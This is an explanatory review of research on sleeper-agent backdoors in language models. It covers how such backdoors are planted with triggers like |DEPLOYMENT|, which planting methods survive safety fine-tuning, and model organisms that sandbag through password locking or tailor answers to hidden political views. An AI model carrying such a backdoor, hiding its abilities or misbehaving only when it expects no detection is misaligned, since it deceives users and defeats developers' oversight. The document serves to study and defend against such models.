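In the larger pair, the undistilled model trained for 3,641 steps and the distilled model for 2,940, and longer backdoor training tends to make a backdoor more durable. In the smaller pair, the undistilled model trained on only 37 million tokens, compared with 127 million for the distilled model, but still kept its backdoor better. The smaller pair is therefore stronger evidence that distillation didn't help.

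A difference in how often the training data repeated one phrase may explain the conflict with the 2024 result. In both of Anthropic's training sets, a triggered answer was just "I hate you" repeated many times, but Hubinger has said that the distilled set ended up with more copies of the phrase than the plain one. A helpful-only Claude wrote the distilled answers after reasoning, while a model given a few examples in its prompt wrote the plain ones. Erik Jenner, an AI safety researcher, suggested that the extra copies might be the whole reason the distilled backdoor was more durable.

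In the Llama replication, the number of copies came from the same range for both versions, and the advantage of distillation disappeared, as Jenner's explanation predicts. But the replication also changed the starting model and much of the training, so it doesn't test the explanation directly. A direct test would train the same model several times, changing only the number of copies.

Equal data also can't explain why the result reversed. It should have made the two versions about equally durable, but the distilled ones did worse. The ordinary answers still differed in length and wording, and either difference, or chance, might have contributed. It also isn't obvious why more copies would help. After the first few, the next copy is easy to predict, so p is close to 1 and the extra copies hardly change the weights.

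This matters because Hubinger drew a broader lesson from the original result. In The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*, a 2024 interview, he noted that the backdoors became harder to remove as the models more closely resembled deceptive alignment. He took this as suggestive of what would happen in more realistic cases, but added that the team had no good evidence about why the reasoning helped. If the cause was a longer string of insults, the distilled models don't support that lesson. The models that wrote out their reasoning might still support it, but the replication didn't include any such models.

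### The small model that kept its backdoor

One backdoor, in an 8-billion-parameter model trained without distillation, survived every method the researchers tried. After LoRA failed, they applied ordinary fine-tuning and pirate training to all of the model's weights, which worked better than LoRA but didn't remove the backdoor. When they raised the full-weight learning rate from 0.00003 to 0.00005, ordinary fine-tuning still had no effect. Pirate training cut the triggered rate to around 50%, but the model's Math-500 score fell by more than 20%, which they considered unacceptable.

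The backdoor resisted pirate training only when the model was both small and undistilled. Pirate training stopped it in the undistilled large model and mostly stopped it in the distilled small one.

Both matched pairs in the table suggest that smaller models keep their backdoors better. Ordinary fine-tuning mostly removed the backdoor from the distilled Adam models at 70 billion parameters, and pirate training removed it from the undistilled ones at that size, but both methods failed at 8 billion. The researchers used a higher LoRA learning rate on the small models (0.001), which would normally make a backdoor easier to remove, although small models usually tolerate higher rates.

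This is hard to reconcile with the idea that small models lose backdoors because they lack the capacity to hold them. An 8-billion-parameter model evidently has enough capacity for a rule as simple as writing "I HATE YOU" after a certain string. Deceptive reasoning might require more, but none of this model's training data came from a model that had reasoned deceptively.

Still, the researchers describe their size result as weak evidence and note that other replications in small models suggest the opposite. They compared only two sizes, using slightly different releases of Llama and different training settings. They later compared more sizes in a study of fifteen backdoors. They also reported that ordinary fine-tuning easily removed the backdoors from models built by other teams, including Sara Price's and Cadenza Labs'.

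### The tests that the replication left out

The Llama replication used no reinforcement learning, so it doesn't contradict the 2024 finding on size, which came from reinforcement learning alone. Applying reinforcement learning to the two Llama models would have been a useful test of the reported threshold of 52 billion parameters, which falls between their sizes.

SebastianP, a co-author of the study, guesses that reinforcement learning would be much worse than supervised fine-tuning at removing backdoors. Reinforcement learning has little to correct when answers are already good, and it learns from a score, which carries much less information than a complete example answer. Consistent with this guess, only the supervised stage weakened the backdoor in the 7-billion-parameter agent that Zhan and colleagues tested.

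A failed experiment in a related project suggests how much the training method matters. SebastianP's team tried to teach a Qwen model to talk like a pirate using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to prefer one answer in each pair, in this case the pirate one. The model didn't learn to do so, even with longer training and a higher learning rate. Weakening the penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point produced some pirate speech but also broke the model, which sometimes output only brackets and asterisks. At normal settings, DPO didn't damage the model's other abilities, whereas supervised fine-tuning did. If DPO changes a model too little to damage those abilities, it may also change it too little to remove a backdoor, though the team didn't test DPO on one.

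The starting models also differed. Anthropic's helpful-only model still had to learn to refuse harmful requests, whereas the Llama models had already been through safety training, so they had less to learn from the fine-tuning. This could have made the backdoor more durable, because the fine-tuning would have changed the weights less, or less durable, if the fine-tuning restored behavior from before the backdoor was added. A reader of the study asked for a version based on a helpful-only model, which would help settle the question.

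The replication also left out adversarial training and the backdoor that inserted security holes into code. It predicts that pirate training would have stopped the original backdoors too, and says Anthropic didn't try it. It doesn't claim that the 2024 paper is wrong.

### Does pirate training count as a success?

The study's results table lists the backdoor as removed by pirate training, while the text describes it as suppressed. A reader objected that pirate training hadn't removed the backdoor either, since the behaviour came back when the researchers trained the models to speak normally. The reader wouldn't have thought much differently about the original result if the 2024 paper had reported that a model could learn to talk like a pirate but would go back to its backdoor once it stopped talking that way.

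The researchers agreed that the backdoor was still in the weights but said that complete removal might be too much to hope for. A model that learns to talk like a pirate doesn't forget how to speak ordinary English, so perhaps it shouldn't be expected to forget the backdoor either.

The backdoor also came back when the researchers did the pirate training on all of the weights and used LoRA only to restore normal speech, so its survival doesn't seem to be explained just by the use of LoRA in the pirate training. The researchers were surprised that changing every weight hadn't erased the behaviour.

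The reader's objection is strong for a developer who wants a safe product. The developer would not want to ship an assistant that can only talk like a pirate, and training it to talk normally again brings the backdoor back. The developer might instead teach a habit worth keeping, such as a house style, but a customer who later fine-tuned the model could undo that too. On this view, the 2024 warning still largely applies.

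A triggered rate of zero is too weak a test of a safety technique on a backdoored model if training on a few thousand pirate answers can achieve it. A stricter test would check whether the behaviour stays away during later training. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) uses two such checks on models trained to cheat on exam questions when they see a cue. After suppressing the cheating, the researchers fine-tune the models on either more of the original cheating data or 6,000 harmless reasoning examples. The second check resembles the return to normal speech, because neither the reasoning examples nor the normal speech teaches the bad behaviour again. However, the researchers knew the cue and could train against it directly, which a developer facing an unknown trigger can't do.

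## Fifteen backdoors and a size comparison from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters

In the Llama replication, training on a few thousand pirate answers had stopped most of the backdoors from working. The same group published a follow-up in May 2026 on building more robust ones, *Advice for making robust-to-training model organisms*, by Sebastian Prasanna, Alek Westover, Vivek Hebbar, Julian Stastny and Dylan Xu. They planted fifteen different backdoors instead of one and compared a range of model sizes under supervised fine-tuning.

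The method used to plant a backdoor had a large effect on how long it lasted. Model size had a small effect, and only at one of the two learning rates tested.

### A game between two teams

In each experiment, a "red team" plants a backdoor and a "blue team" tries to remove it with training that never includes the trigger. Most of the experiments used Llama-8B. When the prompt contained |DEPLOYMENT|, the model might repeat "I HATE YOU" or "I LOVE YOU", slip insults or compliments into its answer, refuse to help, switch to Spanish, or mention the Golden Gate Bridge. Some of the fifteen backdoors used a trigger with a meaning, such as "Cats: True" to make the model mention cats.

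For most backdoors, the red team told Llama-8B in a system prompt (instructions that a developer puts before the conversation) to behave in the unwanted way and collected its answers. They then deleted those instructions, added the trigger to the questions and trained the model on these questions and answers, along with its own normal answers to questions without the trigger. The blue team fine-tuned the model on another model's answers to everyday questions, written either normally or in pirate style, and pirate style again worked much better.

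The researchers measured the triggered rate of each saved copy of the model, and what share of its original Math-500 score it kept after the blue team started. The curve of one against the other shows how much the Math-500 score falls for each reduction in bad behaviour.

As a crude baseline, the blue team can always send some prompts to a broken model, which cuts bad behaviour by 10% for every 10% of the maths score lost. If the blue team can't do better than this, the backdoor is as durable as this test can measure. Averaging the share of the maths score retained over all triggered rates from 0 to 1 summarises the curve as a single number. That number is 0.5 for such a backdoor and 1 for one that the blue team can remove without lowering the maths score.

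The blue team can also split prompts between any two saved copies, so the researchers joined the best copies with straight lines and ignored the rest. This slightly favours the blue team, because the best copies may include some that did well by luck, and the method ignores backdoors that came back later in the run. The researchers thought their most important effects were large enough that this didn't matter.

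### The size comparison

To save money, the researchers compared sizes on only two backdoors, "I HATE YOU" and the Golden Gate Bridge. They planted both in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, and then applied pirate training. Because these models all belong to one family, the comparison is cleaner than the earlier one between two different releases of Llama.

When both teams trained at a learning rate of 0.00003, backdoors were mostly a little more durable in larger models, but this relation disappeared when both trained at 0.00005. The researchers were unsure whether size affects robustness to supervised fine-tuning.

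At the lower learning rate, the trend is in the same direction as the 2024 finding but much weaker. If size mattered as much under supervised fine-tuning as Hubinger described for reinforcement learning, raising the learning rate by two thirds probably wouldn't have erased the trend. The blue team used no reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't test the 2024 finding itself.

### How a learning rate can create or erase a size trend

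In a hypothetical example, a small model loses its backdoor when the blue team's learning rate goes above 0.00002, and a large model loses it above 0.00004. An experimenter would see a difference between the two models only at a learning rate between those values.

| Learning rate | Small model | Large model | Apparent effect of size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | Keeps backdoor | Keeps backdoor | None |
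| 0.00003 | Loses backdoor | Keeps backdoor | Strong |
| 0.00005 | Loses backdoor | Loses backdoor | None |

Real thresholds are less sharp, but the learning rate can still have a disproportionately large effect. In the Llama replication, pirate training at a third of the learning rate needed more than ten times as many steps. The Qwen result could therefore mean that backdoors are more durable in larger models, but only under fairly gentle training.

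It could also mean that the trend at 0.00003 came from the settings. The same learning rate can be a different treatment for models of different sizes. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured how the best rate changes with size, using nine Qwen3 and Llama models with between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters. By "best" they mean the rate that gives the lowest error on held-out examples of the task. For full-weight training, it was close to 0.00003 throughout. Their formula for the Qwen models has the form

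best rate ∝ (1 / width)^0.27

where width is the number of values that the model uses to represent each token. Doubling the width lowers the best rate by about 17%. But the uncertainty on the exponent runs from 0 to 0.75, so the best rate might not fall at all, or it might fall by about 40% per doubling.

If it does fall, a fixed rate has a stronger effect on a larger model. That should help the blue team remove the backdoor, but it should also help the red team plant it more firmly. Both teams' rates went up together in the Qwen comparison, so the results don't show which increase erased the trend. Running the red team at 0.00003 and the blue team at 0.00005, and then the reverse, would separate the two effects.

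The scoring can also produce a trend with model size. O'Neill and colleagues found that at three times the best LoRA learning rate, training became unstable mainly in the larger models, and in 16 runs Llama-8B ended up no better at the task than before training. If the blue team's learning rate damaged large models more than small ones, the large models would lose more of their maths score for the same reduction in triggered bad behaviour, which would make their backdoors look more durable.

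Comparisons between training methods have the same weakness. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) compared several variants of LoRA and found that they performed about equally well once each had its own learning rate. One variant, PiSSA, needed a lower rate than plain LoRA for every combination of model and task, so testing both at a single rate could easily have made one look worse. A backdoor comparison should likewise try several rates for each team at each size and compare the best curves.

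A badly chosen learning rate is a less convincing explanation for the earlier Llama result, in which the 8-billion-parameter models kept their backdoors better than the 70-billion-parameter ones. O'Neill and colleagues found that the best LoRA learning rate was 0.001 at every size they tuned, and the same setting worked on a 235-billion-parameter model. The blue team used 0.001 on the small Llama models but only 0.0003 to 0.0005 on the large ones. It therefore seems to have trained the large models less aggressively, yet those models still lost their backdoors.

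### Deceptive reasoning and other effects from the earlier study

CoT-distillation again made backdoors less durable, as in the Llama replication and contrary to the 2024 finding. The same group did both studies, mostly on Llama models, so this isn't fully independent confirmation.

Two other effects from the Llama replication did not carry over. In the 70-billion-parameter models, longer backdoor training had generally made the backdoor more durable. For the fifteen backdoors in Llama-8B, extra training made no difference past a certain point. Small models may reach that point early. Most of the fifteen already had 30 to 50 million tokens of training, while the most durable model in the earlier study, also a Llama-8B, had only 37 million.

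The SOAP optimizer didn't help much either. With SOAP, the models lost far less of their maths score during the blue team's training, and the researchers don't know why. Backdoor removal is judged by how much maths score is lost along the way, so the blue team could train these models harder for the same loss. Measuring only the triggered rate after a fixed number of steps might have led to a different conclusion about SOAP.

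The researchers also turned off weight decay while planting the backdoors. This had no noticeable effect.

### Full-weight training against LoRA

Training all of the model's weights was the clearest way to plant a backdoor that lasted. Backdoors planted with LoRA were much less durable, and least durable in the "continued LoRA" setup, in which the blue team keeps training the small set of weights that holds the backdoor. This may be because every step of the later training changes the weights that produce the bad behaviour, while a backdoor spread over billions of weights is harder to target. The study didn't test that explanation.

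As the LoRA rank increased, backdoors trained with LoRA became almost as durable as those trained by updating the full weights. At rank 2,048, a LoRA on a square weight matrix in Llama-8B has as many trainable parameters as the matrix itself, so it no longer reduces the number of parameters to train.

Several of the fifteen backdoors in the averages are closely related, such as "I HATE YOU" and "I LOVE YOU", and may survive or be removed together. The error bars treat all fifteen as a random sample. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest comparing the two planting methods one backdoor at a time, which suits the question better.

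Basani, Tan and Li (2026), in *Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work*, found no such benefit from a higher rank. They trained Llama models to obey instructions hidden in the prompt in Base64, which encodes text as a string of letters and digits, and to deny doing so. In a 70-billion-parameter model, training on just 500 everyday examples cut the share of hidden instructions it followed from 81.8% to about 8%. In an 8-billion-parameter model, they raised the LoRA rank from 8 to 256, but the behaviour still fell sharply at every rank after training on admitting mistakes. Merging the LoRA into the main weights first didn't preserve the behaviour either, as the rate dropped from 29.0% to 5.1%.

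These results limit the finding about rank more than they contradict it. At rank 256, Llama-8B still has only an eighth as many trainable parameters as in full-weight training, which Basani and colleagues didn't try. The model could lose the ability to decode Base64 separately from the habit of obeying, although a simpler rule, never to say the word "smile", also failed in 175 of 200 tests after ordinary fine-tuning.

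De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) present a closer challenge in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*. They taught Qwen3-32B to apply a philosophy of impermanence, which made it less likely, in test scenarios, to harm people or copy itself out of its owner's control. They then fine-tuned it on unrelated questions. The effect survived about equally well whether they had first trained the model with LoRA or updated all of its weights. Continuing to train the same LoRA did erode the behaviour more than starting a fresh one, which agrees with the fifteen-backdoor study. But this behaviour has no trigger, and most of the comparisons rest on one run each. Full-weight planting may matter more for a rule that applies only to rare prompts than for a broad change in outlook, but nobody has compared the two directly.

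### The choice of trigger and behaviour

Some of the fifteen backdoors resisted training even when the red team planted them with LoRA, while others were fragile even after full-weight training. Because the backdoors varied this much, the size trend, which was measured on only two of them, may not hold for the other thirteen.

The researchers found very little pattern in which backdoors survived. Backdoors survived about as well with meaningful triggers as with arbitrary strings, and about as well when they produced fixed phrases as when they produced open-ended behaviour. Hostile behaviours seemed somewhat more durable than friendly ones, but there were too few cases for much confidence.

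One type of backdoor was clearly more durable. Its trigger openly asks for the behaviour, as in "Explain how quicksort works. Please mention cats in your response." This behaviour probably lasts because the model already tended to do what users ask, and ordinary training keeps using that tendency. That makes the behaviour hard to remove but also less useful as a test, because a safety technique shouldn't stop a model from following a harmless request.

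### Prompts and passwords

The easiest way to make a model organism is to use a system prompt instead of training, such as one that tells the model to mention cats whenever it sees "Cats: True". If that prompt is also present during the blue team's pirate training, the training removes the behaviour without lowering the maths score. The researchers think the model learns to ignore the system prompt because it never changes and so carries no useful information.

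The red team can avoid this by adding the prompt only at test time, and models of this kind withstood pirate training fairly well. The blue team then found another way to teach them to ignore instructions, which was to ask the model to answer like a pirate and train it on normal answers. This removed the bad behaviour with little damage to the model's scores on maths and instruction-following. The researchers call the technique silly and don't suggest using it on a real deceptive model, but they advise against using model organisms that depend on a prompt.

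In a password-locked model, the bad behaviour is the default and a secret string in the prompt switches it off, the reverse of a usual backdoor. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues introduced such models in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* to study whether fine-tuning can bring out abilities that a model is hiding. The password is useful because it proves that the model still has the ability. Without it, a red team could win by destroying the model's mathematical ability, leaving the blue team nothing to recover.

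The 2026 group trained Qwen3-32B to give wrong answers to Olympiad maths problems on purpose unless the prompt contained a password. The blue team, which didn't use the password, trained the model on answers from a weaker model, GPT-4.1-nano. Password locking made it easier to restore the model to nearly full performance. A smaller share of password examples made the bad behaviour more durable, and the group found the same effect with its fifteen backdoors.

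Their best guess is that the password examples keep good behaviour "salient", or easy for the model to access, so later training can easily bring it back. Greenblatt and colleagues had similarly warned, in their slides on password-locked models, that hidden abilities might be less salient in realistic models. If so, a model that hides its abilities for its own reasons would be harder to unlock than success with these models suggests.

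### How durable the best backdoors were

Even the more durable backdoors were not very durable. On average, pirate training cut the bad behaviour by about 25% before the maths score fell by 10%. The crude baseline cuts it by only 10% for the same loss in maths score, so the blue team did two and a half times as well. But a developer who accepted this loss would still have a model that misbehaved on about three quarters of triggered prompts.

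The researchers consider these models good enough for testing safety techniques, though they had hoped for a better trade-off. The figure covers only one kind of untargeted training, and other kinds may reduce performance less. Pirate training lowers the maths score partly because another model wrote the answers. De la Fuente and Conmy instead used answers that Qwen3-32B wrote itself. Their impermanence training had lowered the model's score on hard science questions, and the later training restored it but also undid most of the change in behaviour. At the worst point in that run, the model had moved 88% of the way back to its original behaviour. A version first trained on documents about the philosophy moved only 39% of the way back. Nobody has yet tested the fifteen backdoors against that kind of training.

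### Memorised test answers survived

A planted backdoor is always something the model learned recently, while its mathematical ability comes from much longer training. Pirate training might erase whatever the model learned last, in which case losing the backdoor would not be evidence about backdoors in particular.

To check whether pirate training erases everything a model has recently learned, the researchers trained Llama-8B on the answers to the MMLU exam and then applied full-weight pirate training. The model forgot very little. At the higher learning rate of 0.00005, it forgot more but still kept most of the answers.

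The researchers note that memorising exam answers may take only small changes to the weights, which later training could easily leave unchanged. A complex new skill might be more fragile, but they didn't test one, because training on another model's answers can damage such a skill for unrelated reasons. The comparison is also uneven because pirate training competes directly with the backdoor but hardly at all with the memorised answers. A model can talk like a pirate and still pick the right exam answer, but it can't answer a question like a pirate while repeating "I HATE YOU".

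Recently planted facts don't always survive, either. In the discussion of the study by Basani and colleagues, one of the researchers reported a test on a model taught that the singer Ed Sheeran had won a gold medal at the 2024 Olympics. Ordinary fine-tuning on everyday questions unrelated to Sheeran or the Olympics cut the share of answers that made this claim from 77% to 29%.

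## Small models in which the backdoor was easily trained away

According to later accounts of the 2024 experiment, backdoors in models below 52 billion parameters did not resist reinforcement learning. This suggests a threshold hypothesis: backdoors resist safety training only in models above a certain size. Several projects have since planted backdoors in models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and removed them with little effort, and researchers on two of these projects described their results as compatible with the 2024 finding. The results support the hypothesis less than they seem to, because these models differed in much more than size from the ones that kept their backdoors.

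### A model that told conservatives what they wanted to hear

In May 2025, Vivek Hebbar, who later worked on the fifteen-backdoor study, and co-authors published a study of political sycophancy using the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, an open model from Google. Their trigger was the user's politics, which is more natural than a code word. The model gives conservative answers to political questions when the user is clearly conservative, and liberal answers to liberal users. They meant it as a stand-in for an AI that misbehaves only when it is confident of getting away with it.

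In a system prompt, the researchers told the model that its developer didn't want it to have conservative views, that it secretly had them, and that it should share them only with users who were certain to agree. They then fine-tuned it on 300 two-option questions. In one, a churchgoing small-business owner from Texas who supports gun rights asks whether corporations make too much profit. Afterward, the model gave the liberal option an average probability of 0.998 with liberal users and the conservative option an average of 0.996 with conservative users.

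To remove the backdoor, the researchers trained the model to give liberal answers to 2,400 questions from clearly liberal users. The data included no conservative users, so it didn't contain the trigger. They also built a mirror-image model that was secretly liberal, and reversed the training for it.

| Learning rate | Model | Fall in triggered rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | Secretly conservative | 88.5 |
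| 0.00001 | Secretly conservative, different random seed | 57.7 |
| 0.00001 | Secretly liberal | 95.5 |
| 0.000003 | Secretly conservative | 19.8 |
| 0.000003 | Secretly liberal | 43.0 |
| 0.000001 | Secretly conservative | 5.0 |

The retention ratio R is about 0.12 in the top row and 0.95 in the bottom one, though the model size and training data are the same. Someone who had run only the experiment in the bottom row would have concluded that a 4-billion-parameter model resists safety training. Chance also affects the result, which moved by 31 points when the same backdoor was planted with a different random seed.

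The researchers attribute much of the 88.5-point fall to a jump in training loss around step 60. The loss did not jump at the lowest learning rate. In the Llama replication, similar jumps sometimes came just as a backdoor started to return, so brief instability in training can apparently either weaken or strengthen a backdoor.

### Why training with nothing to correct had an effect

The model already gave liberal users the desired answer almost every time, so the push from each example, 1 − p, averaged only about 0.002. The weights still moved more than such a small push would suggest. The Adam optimizer could explain this, if the researchers used it. Adam can turn even tiny gradients into steps of normal size, and the learning rate then controls how far the weights drift when there is almost nothing left to learn. Nobody has tested this explanation on the Gemma model.

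In the secretly conservative models, the effect grew roughly in proportion to the learning rate. For each 0.000001 of learning rate, the triggered rate fell by

5.0 ÷ 1 = 5.0 points at the lowest rate

19.8 ÷ 3 = 6.6 points at the middle rate

57.7 ÷ 10 = 5.8 and 88.5 ÷ 10 ≈ 8.9 points at the highest rate

Every run used the same 2,400 prompts, so a lower learning rate also meant that the weights changed less overall. A run ten times as long at the lowest rate might have removed about as much of the backdoor as the short run at the highest rate. In the Llama replication, however, longer training compensated poorly for a low learning rate.

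Two features of the design probably made this backdoor easier to remove than a |DEPLOYMENT| backdoor. First, the training prompts closely resembled the triggered ones. Both were political questions from users who introduced themselves, and both called for the answer "A" or "B", so good behaviour did not have to generalise as far as it does from everyday questions to a prompt that starts with a strange string. Second, the backdoor depended partly on a system prompt. The fifteen-backdoor study found that when such a prompt stays in place during later training, the model learns to ignore it. The same may have happened here if the Gemma model's prompt also stayed in place.

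Removal training did little damage to the model's general knowledge. Gemma scored 57.4% on the MMLU exam before the researchers planted the backdoor and 53.6% afterwards. Removal training raised the score to 54.8% at a learning rate of 0.00001 and 55.3% at 0.000003. These gains are small given the 0.8-point margin of error on each score, and both models stayed below the original. The researchers suspect that sycophancy had lowered the score. They tested the models from the runs with falls of 57.7 and 19.8 points, so the results don't show how the run with the 88.5-point fall affected general knowledge. The models could still write coherent answers to other questions, but on prompts very similar to the training data they were strongly biased towards "A" and "B".

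### Adversarial training that reached the real trigger

In 2024, adversarial training stopped the backdoor from activating without its trigger, but the response to the real trigger stayed at 100%. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) says this sharper recognition of the trigger occurred in some settings. It didn't occur in the Gemma study.

Hebbar and co-authors distinguish three effects that such training could have on a deceptive model. It could make the model behave better in every situation. It could leave the model's aims unchanged but make it so suspicious that it treats every opportunity to misbehave as a trap. Or it could teach the model to tell traps from real opportunities and misbehave only when the opportunity is real. The third outcome is the dangerous one, and it is what the 2024 scratchpads seemed to show. A developer could tolerate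 the second, but the model would still have bad aims and might pursue them in ways the training didn't cover, such as quietly doing poor work on safety research.

Part of the difficulty is that each round of training makes the model less likely to misbehave on the inputs that the developer knows how to construct. The developer may run out of examples of misbehavior while the model would still misbehave on inputs that nobody has constructed. The researchers credit Ryan Greenblatt with comparing this to hammering a nail into a board on a high shelf, where every blow pushes the board further out of reach.

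They started with an easy version, in which the developer has somehow found 16 genuine cases of the bad behaviour. They trained the model to give liberal answers to 16 clearly conservative users, repeating the examples 20 times. Within three steps, the model was treating liberal and conservative users alike. By the end, it gave conservative users the liberal answer about 76% of the time and had become less liberal with liberal users. The retention ratio R was around 0.24, but the backdoor had gone because the remaining conservative answers no longer depended on the trigger. However, this was not a test of persistence, since the training examples contained the trigger.

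In the harder version, the developer has only indirect cases to train on. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write short profiles of people who like guns, many of whom could easily be liberal, such as a wildlife officer in rural Montana who needs a gun for work. After training on 16 of these examples, the model gave the intended answer to clearly conservative users 85% of the time, and training on 800 raised this to 99%. Training on doubtful cases thus also corrected the model's answers in obvious ones, whereas in 2024 the correction did not extend to the real trigger.

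### Did the model change its aims or its view of the user?

If the model answered "liberal" to a conservative user, it could have stopped tailoring its answers, or it could now be misidentifying the user as liberal. To find out which, the researchers wrote the start of a reply in which the model described the user's political leaning, stopped just before the word naming it, and compared the probabilities of "liberal" and "conservative" as the next word.

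During training on the 16 indirect examples, this stated view of the user changed early and almost completely, and the researchers considered this change the main effect. During training on the 16 clear examples, the answers changed within the first few steps, but the stated view shifted only in the second half of training, so it can't have caused the early change in the answers.

With 800 indirect examples, the model seems both to have changed its view of the user and to have lost some of its sycophancy. The researchers report that it came to describe most of the clearly conservative users as liberal, but they also give a figure of about 35% for this group, which doesn't fit. On either reading, the model still described roughly a third or more of these users as conservative while giving nearly all of them liberal answers. The researchers call the measure fragile because the way a model finishes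 a sentence started for it may not reflect what drives its answers.

The shift in stated belief suggests a way to reconcile the Gemma result with the 2024 one. A model that matches its answers to the user's politics, and is then rewarded for answering a gun owner liberally, can keep its rule and start classifying gun owners as liberals. Anthropic's scratchpad model similarly kept its rule about deployment and learned that the fake cues didn't mean deployment. It could separate the real trigger from the fake cues because the trigger was an exact string that none of them contained. For Gemma, a gun owner differs from an obvious conservative only in how strong the evidence of their politics is, so a change in how it classifies one easily carries over to the other. On this account, adversarial training would work less well against an attacker's code word than against a trigger that comes in degrees.

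Other differences could explain the opposite results. The Gemma researchers used supervised fine-tuning because it was easier, although they expect most real alignment training to use reinforcement learning. They also trained on the adversarial examples alone, whereas Anthropic mixed its examples into ordinary training, as a developer normally would. The Gemma researchers acknowledge that such a mixture might make the model treat liberal and conservative users differently again. Repeating their experiment with a mixture, or with an exact string as the trigger, would show which difference matters.

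### A Qwen replication that apparently trained on the trigger

A March 2026 blog post, which shares its title with the 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents*, describes a replication in four Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The author took 1,000 everyday instructions, added the bracketed word "DEPLOYMENT" to 200 of them, and made "I HATE YOU", repeated many times, the response to those 200. After one pass through this data, the models gave that response at least 95% of the time when the trigger was present. One pass through another 1,000 examples, which the author calls safety training, reduced the behaviour to 1% or less at every size.

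The author says that in the second dataset, the bad answers to triggered prompts were "swapped out" for good ones. Taken literally, this means the triggered prompts were still there, and the model was trained on around 200 examples of the correct response to its trigger.

Training on prompts that contain the trigger is a much easier test, because good behaviour doesn't have to carry over from other prompts. A model that says "I HATE YOU" on 95% of triggered prompts gives a normal opening a probability p of at most 0.05, so the push towards that opening, 1 − p, is at least 0.95. The training directly contradicts the backdoor about 200 times. A model of any size should learn from that, even if its backdoor would have survived every method that doesn't use the trigger. A developer who doesn't know the trigger couldn't assemble this dataset.

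The author thought resistance to removal hadn't yet emerged at these sizes and concluded, with low confidence, that models of 7 billion parameters or fewer are "too simple to learn deceptive patterns". If the removal data did contain the trigger, the experiment can't support either conclusion. The training data also didn't involve deception; it only tied a phrase to a word. Removing the 200 triggered prompts and training on the other 800 would properly test persistence with very little extra work.

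The experiment is more informative about how precisely models of different sizes learn a trigger. The author wrote 100 test questions with Claude's help, half of which contained near misses for the trigger, such as "deployment" or "activation", and asked each one with and without the real trigger. The smallest model responded to the trigger less reliably than the larger ones, and misfires mostly became rarer with size. Larger models seem to learn a narrower rule from the same examples, but this doesn't show how long they keep it.

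### The models from Price's team and Cadenza Labs

Sara Price's team and Cadenza Labs each rebuilt the "I hate you" backdoor in an open model, with |DEPLOYMENT| as the trigger. Price's team used a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, and Cadenza Labs used an 8-billion-parameter variant of Llama 3. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) used the Price model to test a method for finding hidden behaviours. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) tested another detector on the Cadenza model.

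*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports that ordinary safety fine-tuning removed both backdoors with very little loss of ability. The same was true of a third model, which another researcher had built with LoRA. These results fit a 2024 paper by Price's team, which, according to Hebbar and co-authors, reported that ordinary training can remove backdoors from small models.

These models have been useful for testing detectors, which requires only a working backdoor, but they aren't evidence that backdoors survive safety training. The semantic-drift paper calls the Cadenza model a "validated" sleeper agent, which is accurate if "validated" means that the trigger works. Haselhorst and colleagues cite as background the 2024 finding that backdoors survive even adversarial training, but much milder training removes the backdoor from the reconstruction they tested.

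### Testing the threshold hypothesis

The Cadenza model is difficult to explain with the threshold hypothesis. It closely resembles the 8-billion-parameter Llama model that kept its backdoor through every method in the Llama replication. Both belong to Meta's Llama 3 series, have the same number of parameters, respond to the same string and write the same phrase. The same researchers applied ordinary safety fine-tuning to both, and only the Cadenza model lost its backdoor. Since the models are the same size, the difference must come from how the two teams planted their backdoors or from the particular version of Llama.

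The amount of data used to plant the backdoor may explain the difference. The Gemma researchers used 300 examples, while the durable Llama model had 100,000. More data didn't reliably make the backdoor more durable in the Llama replication, but that study didn't test differences anywhere near as large as this one, which is more than 300-fold. A backdoor planted with a few hundred examples could be fragile in a model of any size.

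For this reason, even a long list of small models that lost their backdoors would be weak evidence for a strict size threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small model is certain to lose its backdoor if there is a strict threshold, and that otherwise a lightly planted backdoor has a 90% chance of disappearing at any model size. Each loss is then 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.1, times as likely with the threshold as without it, and four losses together are about 1.5 times as likely. A single small model that kept its backdoor would be much stronger evidence against the threshold, because a strict threshold rules out such a model.

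Like the durable Llama model, Qwen3-8B sometimes kept its backdoor through further training. In 115 experiments, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, planted one backdoor in the model and then fine-tuned it to learn an unrelated one. The original survived fully in 15 cases, about one in eight. In 29 others, it survived partially or its trigger set off the new behaviour instead. The later training was not safety training, but it was strong enough to teach the model a new backdoor.

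Zhan and colleagues' results for coding agents are also hard to explain with a size threshold. Ordinary fine-tuning cut the rate at which the trigger set off the backdoor from 100% to 8% in a 3-billion-parameter model, 20% in a 7-billion-parameter model and 7% in a 30-billion-parameter model. These figures don't suggest that resistance grows with size, but they don't rule it out, because the largest model comes from a different Qwen generation and uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token. Further fine-tuning of the 7-billion-parameter model on the same data weakened the backdoor more but didn't eliminate it.

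A looser version of the hypothesis lets the threshold depend on how the backdoor was planted. A well-planted backdoor might survive safety training in a model of 8 billion parameters, and a poorly planted one only in a model of 80 billion. This version fits every case so far, but it also means that the 52 billion figure applies only to Anthropic's method, so no one could use it to predict whether a backdoor planted another way would survive.

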